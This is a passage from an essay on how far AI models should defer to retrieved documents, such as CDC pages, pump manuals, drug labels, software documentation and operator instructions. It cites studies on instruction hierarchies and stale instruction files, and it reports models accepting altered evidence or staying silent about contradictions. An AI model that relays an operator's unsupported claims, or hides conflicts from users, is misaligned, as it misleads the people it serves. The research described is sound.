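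Both models can move away from an option when a hint counts against it. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* C, the odds on C fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. So the models may have mishandled the unreliable predictor because they failed to work out what its unreliability implied. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they also moved slightly towards an option suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". In another test, the professor's opinion appeared in a mock web page, with a warning not to rely on it. The opinion still multiplied Qwen's odds on the professor's option by about 5.5, compared with 39 without the warning.

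Guo and colleagues suggest that training might cause this. They trained a very small network on artificial questions and rewarded it for following hints, whether or not the source was informative. It learned to follow the uninformative source too. They don't claim to have shown that this happened to Qwen and Gemma.

Because b is close to 1, these models seem to add a source's opinion to their own, as the total-evidence view requires. But that view also requires weighting the source by its reliability, which the models mostly didn't do. Such a model would use the right method on the pump manual but could still end up with a bad credence, because it might count a random forum post almost as heavily as the manufacturer.

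Larger models may do better than the ones in this experiment, which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that a stronger model can make good use of a stated reliability. Guo and colleagues needed hundreds of runs for every prompt, which was too expensive with big models, and they leave open whether those models would show the same pattern. A one-line hint about an exam question is also very different from a page of a manual that gives its reasons, so even if b is 1 for the professor, it could be different for the manual.

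## Which view suits official sources?

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, government agencies influenced models more than any other kind of source. How far a model should defer to an agency depends on whether the agency's statement settles a question, as a shop's returns policy does, or only reports on it.

A decree that names a place settles the place's official name. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. A model trained mainly on text from the years in between might have learned "Nur-Sultan" as the capital's name. Once it reads the 2022 decree, it should answer "Astana" on either view.

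A statistical office's estimate of economic growth only reports a fact that the office doesn't decide, and the estimate may be wrong. Some documents both settle a question and report facts. A vaccination schedule settles which doses an agency recommends, but when a parent asks whether the second measles dose is worth having, the answer depends on facts about measles that the schedule can only report.

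### What a statute settles

If a model remembers a speed limit of 80 but the statute in force sets it at 70, the limit is 70. Law can therefore look like the clearest case of preemption, especially since Raz developed the idea for authorities that give orders. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, thinks this view overstates what the law demands.

Raz holds that authority consists in giving people preemptive reasons, and that law by its nature claims authority. It seems to follow that law claims to preempt people's reasons. Ehrenberg replies that a claim doesn't include everything that follows from it. Someone who claims that a glass contains water isn't claiming that it contains hydrogen and oxygen. In his view, law claims a right to control what people do, and it is generally indifferent to why they do it. Suppose a police officer tells drivers to take a detour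 because of construction. They comply equally well whether they take it to avoid the construction, to avoid a fine or because the officer told them to.

Ehrenberg has two further arguments. First, many legal systems allow a defense of necessity, under which a driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to hospital might escape conviction. There, a person's own reasons can defeat the rule, potentially even reasons that the legislature considered and rejected. Second, laws have gaps. If a by-law requires dogs to be on a lead "near" a playground, a dog owner has to judge for herself what counts as near, and she may need the reasons that the by-law was supposed to replace. Ehrenberg admits that the first argument works only where the defense exists, and the second only against people who accept that law has gaps.

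Ehrenberg thinks that people who accept the law's authority do let it replace their contrary reasons, and the points above don't count against such preemption. But they do limit what a model should take from a statute. The statute replaces the model's memory of the speed limit, but it doesn't alone settle whether the driver with the dying passenger is guilty, which depends on other law, or what she ought to do.

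### Why official reports usually deserve deference

When an official document only reports facts, the agency that issued it usually has big advantages over a language model. A statistical office can require thousands of firms to answer its questions, and a health agency receives case reports from every region. Agencies also have procedures for checking figures before they publish them, and courts and legislatures can make them explain their mistakes.

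With a source this good, the two views hardly differ. Suppose an office is right 98 per cent of the time and a model with independent errors is right 70 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the odds in favor of the office's answer are 49 divided by 7/3, or 21 to 1. A weighing model ends with a credence of about 0.95 in that answer and a deferring model with 0.98, a difference that matters only when a lot is at stake.

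Official reports also go out of date, and agencies revise them. Suppose a model retrieves a press release that puts growth last spring at 0.2 per cent, but remembers a figure of 0.5. The 0.5 may be the same office's revised estimate, published months after the press release. In that case, a model that let the press release replace its memory would be preferring the office's old estimate to the current one. Preemptionists don't recommend that, but the model can avoid it only by checking the dates.

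The other danger is political pressure. Delay and revision mostly leave traces, such as a date or a version number, but a page rewritten on a minister's orders can look exactly like one rewritten because of new evidence.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has long had a page for parents worried that vaccines cause autism. In August 2025, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* stated that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing" the condition. It cited a 2013 CDC study, which found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt the body to make antibodies. It also cited nine studies that CDC had funded or conducted since 2003, which found no link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.

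On 19 November 2025, CDC replaced this text. The agency now wrote that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "is not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers haven't excluded a link with the vaccines that infants get. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link. CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote attributing this to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

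The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has doubted the safety of vaccines for years. He told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. The head of a group of current and former health officials said that nobody had consulted the CDC's developmental disability staff.

Medical and autism organizations rejected the new text. The American Academy of Pediatrics maintains that studies have repeatedly found no credible link between vaccines and autism. A week after the change, a group of national organizations called the new claim false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), citing nearly three decades of research on millions of people. According to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026), the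 World Health Organization restated in December that there is no causal link. Some researchers also lost trust in the agency beyond this one claim. One researcher interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* expected "more unreliable statements" from its new leadership.

The department changed the page again in July 2026, while the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, was deciding whether to support the nominee to lead the CDC. Cassidy said in a statement that it did so "as a sign of good faith". Owermohle (2026), in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website*, quotes the new wording, which states that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. In the CDC's later version, this sentence replaces the footnote about the Senate, and the key points from November remain.

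Politics therefore shaped both the heading and the text below it. The heading is true, but it stayed on the page because of a deal with a senator, so its presence is no more evidence about vaccines than the text is.

### How much of the new text is true?

Parts of the new text are accurate. A 2012 Institute of Medicine review did find the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But that finding reflects a shortage of good studies of this vaccine, which isn't a sign of harm. The new text acknowledges that official reviews found no association for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, with a high strength of evidence, but then gives the studies' observational design as a reason to doubt them. It also leaves out the 2013 antigen study.

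The central claim is also very weak if taken literally. Studies of this kind can make a link extremely improbable but can't rule it out entirely, so "studies have not ruled out the possibility" would be true even if the chance were one in a million. A model could accept that sentence without changing its credence. The sentence misleads by suggesting that a link is a serious possibility.

Later events give little support to that suggestion. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that nine months after the change, the department's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link. An official who wants to find a link and has a whole department to look for one would probably publish good evidence as soon as he had it, so its absence counts slightly against a link. Journals have also withdrawn or questioned at least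 three papers that Kennedy often cites. *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized* (Truthout, 2026) reports that the CDC had used one of them to justify its new wording.

### What each view advises

Suppose a parent asks a model whether vaccines cause autism, and the model retrieves the CDC's new page. If the parent had asked for the CDC's official position, the model should simply have reported it, because the page settles what that position is. But the page is only a report on whether vaccines cause autism, and doesn't settle that question.

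Suppose the model's training gave it a credence of 0.001 that childhood vaccines cause some cases of autism. The page doesn't state a credence, so the model has to estimate the one the text expresses, and it estimates 0.2.

Under complete deference, the model moves to 0.2. On Zagzebski's view, it may instead stop treating the CDC as an authority on this question, and it has good reason to do so if it has information about who ordered the change. Grundmann's version gives clearer instructions because it makes an exception for verdicts that seem to rest on considerations from outside the subject. The footnote about the Senate, on the page itself, was a strong hint that this verdict did. Grundmann's version also lets the model consider other experts' views. Even a model whose training ended before November 2025 would have information that the World Health Organization and the CDC's own earlier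 staff had found no link.

Under weighted deference, a model that is 0.9 confident that the agency is better placed moves to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.18. If it learns about Kennedy's order and lowers its trust to 0.05, it gets about 0.011. That is still about eleven times its original credence, because a large number can raise an average substantially even at a small weight.

A weighing model has to estimate how much more probable the new text would be if vaccines did cause autism than if they didn't. With the agency's scientists in charge, the model might put the probability of such a text at 0.5 if there were a link and 0.01 if there weren't, a likelihood ratio of 50. With Kennedy in charge, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of only 1.5, because he would probably have ordered the change even if there were no link.

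| Policy | Credence if the model doesn't know who ordered the change | Credence if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Complete deference, with trust withdrawn in the second case | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Weighted deference, trust 0.9 or 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Weighing, likelihood ratio 50 or 1.5 | 0.048 | 0.0015 |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values. A model that knows how the text came about should barely change its answer under any of the three policies. A model that doesn't know is safest if it weighs the text, because its own evidence still keeps the answer low. Weighing is also the only policy that doesn't require guessing what credence the text expresses, though it requires two other guesses.

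Tests of chatbots don't show whether they let an official document replace their own reasons or add it to them. Researchers put health questions to five chatbots in February 2025, before the change, and about half the answers were problematic. Answers about vaccines were among the best, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026). This is some reason for models to keep what they have learned about vaccines.

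An informal test from after the change is more relevant. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses but answered that the best available evidence shows the vaccine doesn't cause autism. That is how a model should treat a source that settles one question and is unreliable on another. But a model that had never opened the CDC's autism page could have given the same answers.

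### When authorities conflict

A model that retrieves both the CDC's page and the World Health Organization's position has two official sources that disagree. Constantin and Grundmann argue that preemption explains better than the total-evidence view why people should suspend judgment when authorities conflict. On their account, each authority's verdict removes the layperson's own reasons, and if the verdicts are opposite and equally strong, they cancel out, so she has no reasons left for either side.

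They consider the rival explanation that a conflict between authorities shows that nobody can judge the question reliably. In their counterexample, someone sees two authorities disagree and knows that most others side with one of them, but not which one. The broad agreement suggests that the question can be judged reliably, but they say she should still suspend judgment, which the rival explanation can't account for.

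A defender of weighing has a simpler account. Two equally strong, opposing statements have likelihood ratios such as 9 and 1/9, which multiply to 1, so the layperson ends up at her original credence. If she has no evidence of her own, that is 0.5, and she suspends judgment. If her credence was 0.7, she ends up at 0.7, whereas Constantin and Grundmann would put her at 0.5.

Which is more accurate depends on how good her judgment is on questions that divide authorities. If she is right 70 per cent of the time on those too, keeping 0.7 gives a mean squared error of 0.21, against 0.25 for suspending judgment. But authorities tend to disagree about hard questions. If she does no better than chance on these and doesn't realize it, keeping 0.7 gives an error of 0.29. Preemption is therefore safer for someone who can't tell which questions are too hard for her.

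Suspending judgment would be a bad response to the CDC's page, however, because a credence of 0.5 that vaccines cause autism is higher than either authority's. Constantin and Grundmann limit their argument to credences equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, and accept that averaging may be better in other cases. If one source's credence is 0.2 and the other's is 0.001, the average is about 0.1.

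Weighted deference suggests following whichever authority is likely to be most accurate. Once the model defers to that one, the others are no longer better informed than it is, so they stop being authorities for it. If it's unclear which is best, the model weights each by the probability that it is. Three authorities that are equally likely to be best get a third each. The order in which the model reads them makes no difference, unlike under Roussos's rule, where the model adopts the last forecast it reads. Equal weights would still be a mistake here. With the American Academy of Pediatrics added at 0.001, they give an average of about 0.067, but a model that had information about how the CDC's text came about should give that text almost no weight.

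The number of organizations on each side matters less than it seems. The pediatricians and the World Health Organization rely on many of the same studies, so their findings aren't independent, but their agreement does show that two sets of experts read those studies the same way. A weighing model should count the shared studies once and add a little weight for the agreement on how to read them.

Whoever chooses a model's sources can also keep conflicting views out of its input. In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions and found both right and wrong answers. She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In a system like this, views on vaccines that conflict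 with those agencies' views can come only from the model's stored knowledge. If the model let the supplied page replace everything it had learned, its answers could not include the rest of the medical world's disagreement.

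## Which view suits technical manuals?

A pump maker has much less reason than a politician to misstate the facts, because bolts snap and customers complain if its manual gives the wrong torque. It also knows things about the pump that outsiders don't, since its engineers chose the gasket and tested the joint.

People also tend to consult manuals on very narrow questions. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes a question-answering system for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. One test question is about the torque for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts. General knowledge of aircraft is little help in finding the answer, which is 450 to 500 inch-pounds (about 51 to 56 newton metres).

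A model's stored knowledge is often weak on such questions because it mixes versions and similar products. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* that models may learn from code written for old versions of a software library as well as the current one. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents that change over time. From memory, the models could recall that a document existed but scored only 4 to 12 per cent on a strict test that depended on knowing which version applied.

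When a model remembers a torque of 60 newton metres but the pump's manual lists 45, the remembered figure is evidence against the manual only if the model is more likely to remember 60 when 60 is right for this pump than when it is wrong.

Suppose the model remembers 60 for 70 per cent of the pumps that need 60, and for 50 per cent of the pumps that need 45. Its memory then favors 60 by a likelihood ratio of 1.4, while the manual favors 45 by a ratio of 19. If the model has no other reason to prefer either figure, the odds on 45 are 19/1.4, or about 13.6 to 1, which gives 45 a credence of 0.93.

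In the first version of this example, the model started with a credence of 0.8 in 60 and ended with 0.83 in 45. If its memory is as mixed as this, the 0.8 was far too high. Preemption gives 0.95, which is much closer to 0.93 than 0.83 is, so it is the safer policy here for a model that can't judge its own memory.

### When the manual is wrong

A manual might misprint 45 as 90. The model's stored knowledge is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a stored figure of 60 would give little more reason to doubt 90 than to doubt 45. A second figure elsewhere in the manual would be a better check.

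The model should reject a figure of 4,500 as absurd, but it should not go straight back to 60. Suppose the scanner drops the decimal point from "45.00" on one page in 1,000, and some other error turns "60.00" into 4,500 on one page in 100,000. Seeing 4,500 is then 100 times as likely if the maker's figure is 45 as if it is 60. Even a model that starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of 45 should move to 25 to 1, a probability of about 0.96.

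This seems to favor weighing, since a model that stopped trusting the page would lose the clue. A preemptionist can reply that the model is working out the manual's original text from the garbled scan and then deferring to that text. On either view, the model should tell the technician that the page has probably lost a decimal point and ask her to check the printed copy.

If the manual is a superseded edition, its figure for a bolt will look ordinary because it was once correct. To spot the error, the model needs information about the manual more than general knowledge of bolts. For example, it may have learned in training that the maker issued a new edition last year. If the new edition came out after training ended, the model can find out about it only from its input or by looking it up.

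The manual may also be for the wrong product. Suppose it gives 45 for the maker's previous pump. This is weak evidence about the new one, because manufacturers reuse parts. If 60 per cent of bolts keep the same torque from one pump to the next, and 45 and 60 are again the only candidates, the likelihood ratio in favor of 45 is:

(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4

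This cancels the ratio of 1.4 in favor of 60 from the model's memory. The odds are then roughly even, so the model should give neither number and ask for the right manual.

Software that searches for documents by similarity can easily cause this problem. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a standard search for a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js also returned text about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2. The hospital system in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* instead uses an exact code to match each prescribed drug to its package insert, though this works only if the codes are right.

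Finally, the manual may not cover the case, and the model may fill the gap by analogy. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a model that had to answer a question about an engine from two vehicle manuals. It gave generic text about engine control units instead of details about that engine's 94-pin connector. A manual is usually only a database-expert, in Hall's terms, so if a technician asks about a bolt that isn't in its table, the model has nothing to defer to. The model can detect such a gap by checking whether the exact part appears in the text.

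Preemption still lets the model check whether the manual is the right edition, is for the right product and covers this bolt. These checks establish whether the manual is an authority on the bolt, and the model can make them without using its own opinion of the torque. Preemption only rules out using the remembered 60 to second-guess an ordinary figure in the right manual, and the 60 is barely useful for that. This makes technical manuals the strongest case for preemption.

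### Drug labels

A drug's official label is a kind of manual. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) had five versions of the Qwen2.5 model answer multiple-choice questions from memory, some of them about contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug. The models chose the right contraindication 22 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The larger versions correctly identified what a drug treats about half the time.

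Rayeed and colleagues then gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each a passage to read. On 135 questions where the US label named the contraindication, the models got 40 per cent right with a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts, and 56 per cent with a passage from the label. On questions where the label didn't name it, the label passage made them slightly less accurate.

Some errors came from analogy. A warning against using a drug in liver disease leaves unclear whether cirrhosis is included. When a passage from Wikipedia or the abstracts named only such a broad family of diseases, the models often picked a related disease. They were also less likely to answer that they lacked the information than when the passage didn't mention the family.

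A model can also miss a warning by reading only the section where it expects to find one. The label's "Contraindications" section listed only 2.6 per cent of the contraindications in the sample, while the whole label listed 22.9 per cent.

Rayeed and colleagues didn't test labels that contradict what a model has learned. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues came closest in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), where they replaced the treatments in clinical trial evidence with invented words, toxic substances and other substitutes. Leading models mostly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. A report that a poison works as a treatment is as implausible as the torque figure of 4,500 newton metres, and a model following either view should have questioned it. The questions were about the supplied evidence, though, so the models may have interpreted the task as only summarizing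 it.

### Software documentation

Software makes it easier to test whether models follow documentation over what they have learned, because libraries change often and anyone can run the code. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries. They gave each change to 11 models, all now old, whose training had ended before the changes, and asked for a short program using the new or altered function.

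When the models had only a brief description of the change, 75 per cent of their programs made at least some use of it, and 43 per cent of those ran. With the full documentation, 93 per cent made some use of it, and 66 per cent of those ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their work raised the share that ran to about 74 per cent.

Stored knowledge still had some influence. With the documentation, the models adopted about 97 per cent of the new functions but only 87 per cent of the changes to existing ones. Models can fall back on old usage only for existing functions, although changes to these functions are also often small and easy to miss.

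Even with reasoning and checking, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not follow the change. Of these, 42 per cent left it out altogether, 16 per cent used only the old function, and 12 per cent mixed old and new. In one case, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use a new function, "unique_values", but it called the older "unique" and used the new name as a label for the result.

Another 781 programs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters (the inputs a function accepts) caused 27 per cent of these failures, and 48 per cent were unrelated to the change. Only about 2 per cent of all the programs clearly went back to the old usage, alone or mixed with the new. So the models usually deferred to the documentation, but they often couldn't program well enough to use it correctly.

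In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,670 tasks that it had failed without documentation. It solved 71 per cent when given the full documentation for the right function. It did worse when given the top five results of a search through documentation for many functions, even if the right function was among them. Adding a description of the parameters to the usage examples raised success from 61 to 71 per cent for functions whose parameters had changed, but made almost no difference for new functions. Stating the change explicitly seems to help a model stop calling the function the old way.

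*That's Deprecated!* found much more resistance. It told Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that parts of Python they had just used were deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using them. The models mostly kept using them. But the deprecations were invented, and the models complied least when the notice concerned basic symbols such as the plus sign. Python's developers are very unlikely to deprecate such symbols, so a model that weighs its evidence should be hardest to convince about those.

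### Following documentation that is out of date

Coding agents, which are models that edit and run software by themselves, usually start by reading an instruction file that describes how a project works and what conventions its code follows. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which this file prescribed one convention while all the existing code used another. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

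The agents followed the file in 90 per cent of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. When Xu and Wu added one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence, 91 per cent of the choices matched the code.

Claude Code therefore noticed a possible defeater but didn't treat it as one. Xu and Wu think this is because the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. If so, Claude Code treated the file as an authority on how the project is written because it was an instruction, even though the code was better evidence of that. Following such a file can still be right, since it may record a new policy that the code doesn't yet reflect.

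Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (*When Instruction Files Go Stale*, 2026) tested agents on outdated instructions from real projects. One file gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They found the right tests within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the file. Recovery can take longer, as in *Codified Context* (2026), which reports that an outdated specification led an agent to write code that looked correct and failed only in testing.

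An agent can try a command first and check the manual's edition afterwards, but a technician who applies the wrong torque may break the bolt. The model therefore has to check the edition of a pump manual before it answers.

### Documentation against an agent's saved notes

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested documentation of procedures against an agent's "memory", which here means notes about the user that the software has saved from earlier sessions and adds to the input.

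Each of the 52 scenarios contained one contradiction between the notes and the documentation. In a factual conflict, for example, the notes gave an old server address and the documentation required a new one. Procedural conflicts were about how to do a task, format conflicts about how to present the result, and permission conflicts about whether the agent could act at all. A program checked the agent's action or reply to determine which source the agent had followed.

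Pandey ran each scenario three times on three open-weight models, with the notes and documentation in either order. In a further condition, an added rule told the models that the documentation "MUST take absolute and total precedence". This is close to ordering a model to preempt. The table shows how often the models followed the documentation, without the rule and then with it:

| Model | Factual | Procedural | Format |
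|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% → 41% | 48% → 36% | 39% → 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% → 87% | 84% → 92% | 32% → 83% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88% → 100% | 94% → 100% | 87% → 97% |

The rule helped the two stronger models, but Llama 3.3 70B still followed the notes in 13 per cent of factual conflicts and 17 per cent of format conflicts. The smallest model did worse with the rule on factual and procedural conflicts. Those drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the rule clearly didn't work on that model. An operator therefore can't count on getting preemption by asking for it.

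Without the rule, both Llama models usually followed the documentation on facts and procedures, or came close to an even split, and mostly followed the notes on format. That division is reasonable, because a manual isn't an authority on how a particular user likes her answers formatted, but the rule overrode it. The models disagreed most about permissions, and Pandey warns that a general rule of precedence can override limits users have set on what an agent may do. A rule limited to subjects on which the documentation is an authority would avoid both problems.

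All three models also followed the documentation more often on factual and procedural conflicts, by 6 to 28 percentage points, when the order of the two sources put it closer to the user's request. Neither view gives any weight to where a statement appears in the input.

In 89 per cent of all runs, the model didn't mention the contradiction. If a model answering the technician did the same, she would get "45" with no hint that another figure exists, and no reason to compare the number on the pump with the one on the manual's cover.

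## Which view suits reference material supplied by an operator?

An operator who supplies a document can also give the model orders, and the two often arrive in the same block of text. Suppose an online health shop deploys a model to answer customers' questions, and its standing instructions include these three lines:

1. Customers can return unopened products within 30 days.
2. Sleep capsules, bottle of 60: $24.
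3. Our sleep capsules cure insomnia.

The shop has authority over what the model does, which is the kind of authority Raz originally wrote about. If the shop tells the model to discuss only the shop's products, the model should do so even when a customer asks about a rival's. The shop's epistemic authority is separate and varies from line to line of the reference material.

The first line settles the question it is about because the shop sets the policy, not because the shop deployed the model. A price-comparison site that deployed the model and copied in the shop's policy would have the same authority over the model, but its copy would only report the policy and could be out of date. If a customer pasted the shop's current policy into another company's model, the limit would still be 30 days, even though the shop can't give that model orders.

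The price list is mostly a report of what the checkout charges. The shop is a far better source for this than the model, whose stored price, if any, probably comes from an old web page. An old price is very weak evidence of today's, so replacing it with the list's price loses almost no information.

The shop can't settle whether its capsules cure insomnia. Its word is also poor evidence, because it would probably say they did even if they didn't. Suppose 95 per cent of shops whose capsules worked would make the claim, as would 80 per cent of shops whose capsules didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so a model should raise a credence of 0.02 to about 0.024. If the model gave the claim the weight of a price list that is right 98 per cent of the time (a ratio of 49), it would end up at 0.5. If the model let the claim replace its own reasons and trusted it as much as the price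 list, it would end up at 0.98.

No defender of preemption would recommend 0.98, since the shop isn't an authority on insomnia. A model could only reach that number by mistaking the shop's authority over the model's conduct for authority on medicine. The shop probably is an authority on some related facts, such as how much magnesium a capsule contains, so the model has to judge each line of the shop's material separately.

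Rewriting the third line as an order, "Tell customers that our capsules cure insomnia", would give the model a reason to make the claim but no reason to believe it. Even on Raz's account, where an order excludes acting on certain reasons, the order wouldn't change the model's evidence about insomnia. If the model obeyed, it would be telling customers something in which it has a credence of 0.024.

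### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level, which determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. This resembles preemption. If the shop rules out discussing rival products, a customer's request to hear about one has no weight against the rule, even if she repeats it five times.

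OpenAI recognizes that a model can do harm just by following instructions, so it makes exceptions for certain categories of cases, where it tells the model not to obey. Its examples are self-harm and violence, so it isn't obvious whether a false claim about sleep capsules would qualify.

The Spec's honesty principles are more relevant to the third line. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The shop plainly has an agenda, and a model that let the shop's claim replace everything it had learned about insomnia would pass that agenda on to customers as its own opinion. This principle therefore favors weighing the claim against what the model has learned, at least where the operator has something to sell. But OpenAI also lets developers override most of the Spec's guidelines, within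 limits OpenAI sets, and a customer can't see what a particular shop has changed.

OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. A customer who asks how many nights the capsules take to cure insomnia relies on such a premise, and the operator's own text supports it.

The way a sentence reaches the model also affects its status. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of the Spec, from 2024, that required models to assume that attachments, quoted text and tool outputs contain untrusted data. So if the model finds "Our sleep capsules cure insomnia" through a web search, the sentence is untrusted data. If the shop pastes it into the standing instructions, it becomes part of a message that the model should generally obey, although it is still equally weak evidence about insomnia.

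Anthropic's two examples of how far Claude should trust what it reads suit different views. Being sceptical of a low-quality website means giving its contents little weight. Trusting an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault is more like Lange's "defer unless" rule, so Claude's mild doubts about one of the tool's results wouldn't count. By the same reasoning, Claude should trust the shop's price list unless there is clear evidence of an error, but give little weight to the shop's claim about insomnia.

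Neither company's ranking of instructions would work as a ranking of evidence. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose giving each instruction a numbered privilege that represents its authority over the model's behavior. When two instructions conflict, the one with the higher privilege wins, however small the gap. They say such priorities could also apply to research agents that gather evidence from sources with different levels of trust. But several independent sources can together outweigh a more reliable one, which a strict ranking would never allow.

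Models often fail to follow such rankings, even for instructions. Zhang and colleagues wrote 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege, and counted a task as passed only if the model satisfied every instruction that took precedence. The best models they tested passed fewer than half, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40 per cent.

### Position, role and label

Unlike a user's message, an operator's message usually comes first, has a special role in the chat format, and is often worded as a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these three differences by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing how it reached the model.

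In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the model has to write out some data, and up to five sources each want the field names in a different style, such as "camelCase" or "snake_case". No reply can satisfy more than one of them, and a program records which source the model followed. The researchers ran 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without written reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. The table gives the range for each family of models, as a percentage of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions:

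| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| Operator's line, sent first, wins against a later line | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

The order of the lines has a large effect, which depends on whether they are in the same message. Both Qwen families usually followed later lines instead of the operator's. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above users' messages, followed the operator's line more often. These results exclude replies in which the model took no action. Across all usable replies, the larger gpt-oss model followed the operator 51 per cent of the time and the smaller one 35 per cent.

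Laddha and colleagues also compared an operator's line at the start, in its real role, with the same text in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the line took precedence less often in its real role for every model, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The role itself may not be the cause, because the chat formats put the descriptions of the available tools in the same message as the operator's line. In formatting tasks, which involved no task tools, the drop disappeared, and the real role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points.

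These results don't measure whether a model defers to a document on matters of fact. No style of field name is true or false, and the models had no stored answer for the instructions to contradict. It can also be sensible to follow the later of two instructions, because it may be a correction, whereas a claim about insomnia is no more likely to be true because it comes second. Position does seem to affect factual conflicts too, since Pandey's models followed documentation more often when it was closer to the user's request. But a Qwen model that ignores the shop's formatting rule 90 per cent of the time would not necessarily ignore the shop's claim about the capsules.

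At most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count. It would be worrying if the same held for conflicting facts, because a customer would almost never hear that the model had set aside either the shop's claim or its own evidence.

How an operator words its text may matter more than the message role it arrives in. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, pairs of conflicting instructions on matters such as how many sentences to write. Some prompts put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message. Others put both in the user's message but attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. Zeng estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first word of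 the reply. The system message contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5 per cent of prompts, while the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71 per cent.

Inside the model, the pattern that predicted obedience to the system message differed from the patterns for the other three pairs, which resembled each other. A CEO has authority over what people do, and *Nature* has authority about what is true, so this model seems to have handled these two kinds of authority in a similar way, while the shop's three lines require it to separate them. However, all the instructions were about how to write the reply, and a model might treat *Nature* differently on a question of fact.

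### Warning the model against outside claims

Suppose the shop adds a fourth line: "Other websites will tell you that our capsules don't work. Disregard them."

Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, describes speakers who try to disarm evidence that their listeners haven't come across yet. They typically say something of the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Despite the name, this is different from preemption in Raz's and Zagzebski's sense.

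Begby thinks the strategy can make it rational to disregard the later evidence. He argues that if I am justified in trusting what a speaker tells me, I am normally also justified in trusting her assessment of all the evidence on the subject, which includes her warning. He also argues from probability that evidence I expected tends to change my credence less than evidence that surprises me, and after the warning I expect her opponents to disagree.

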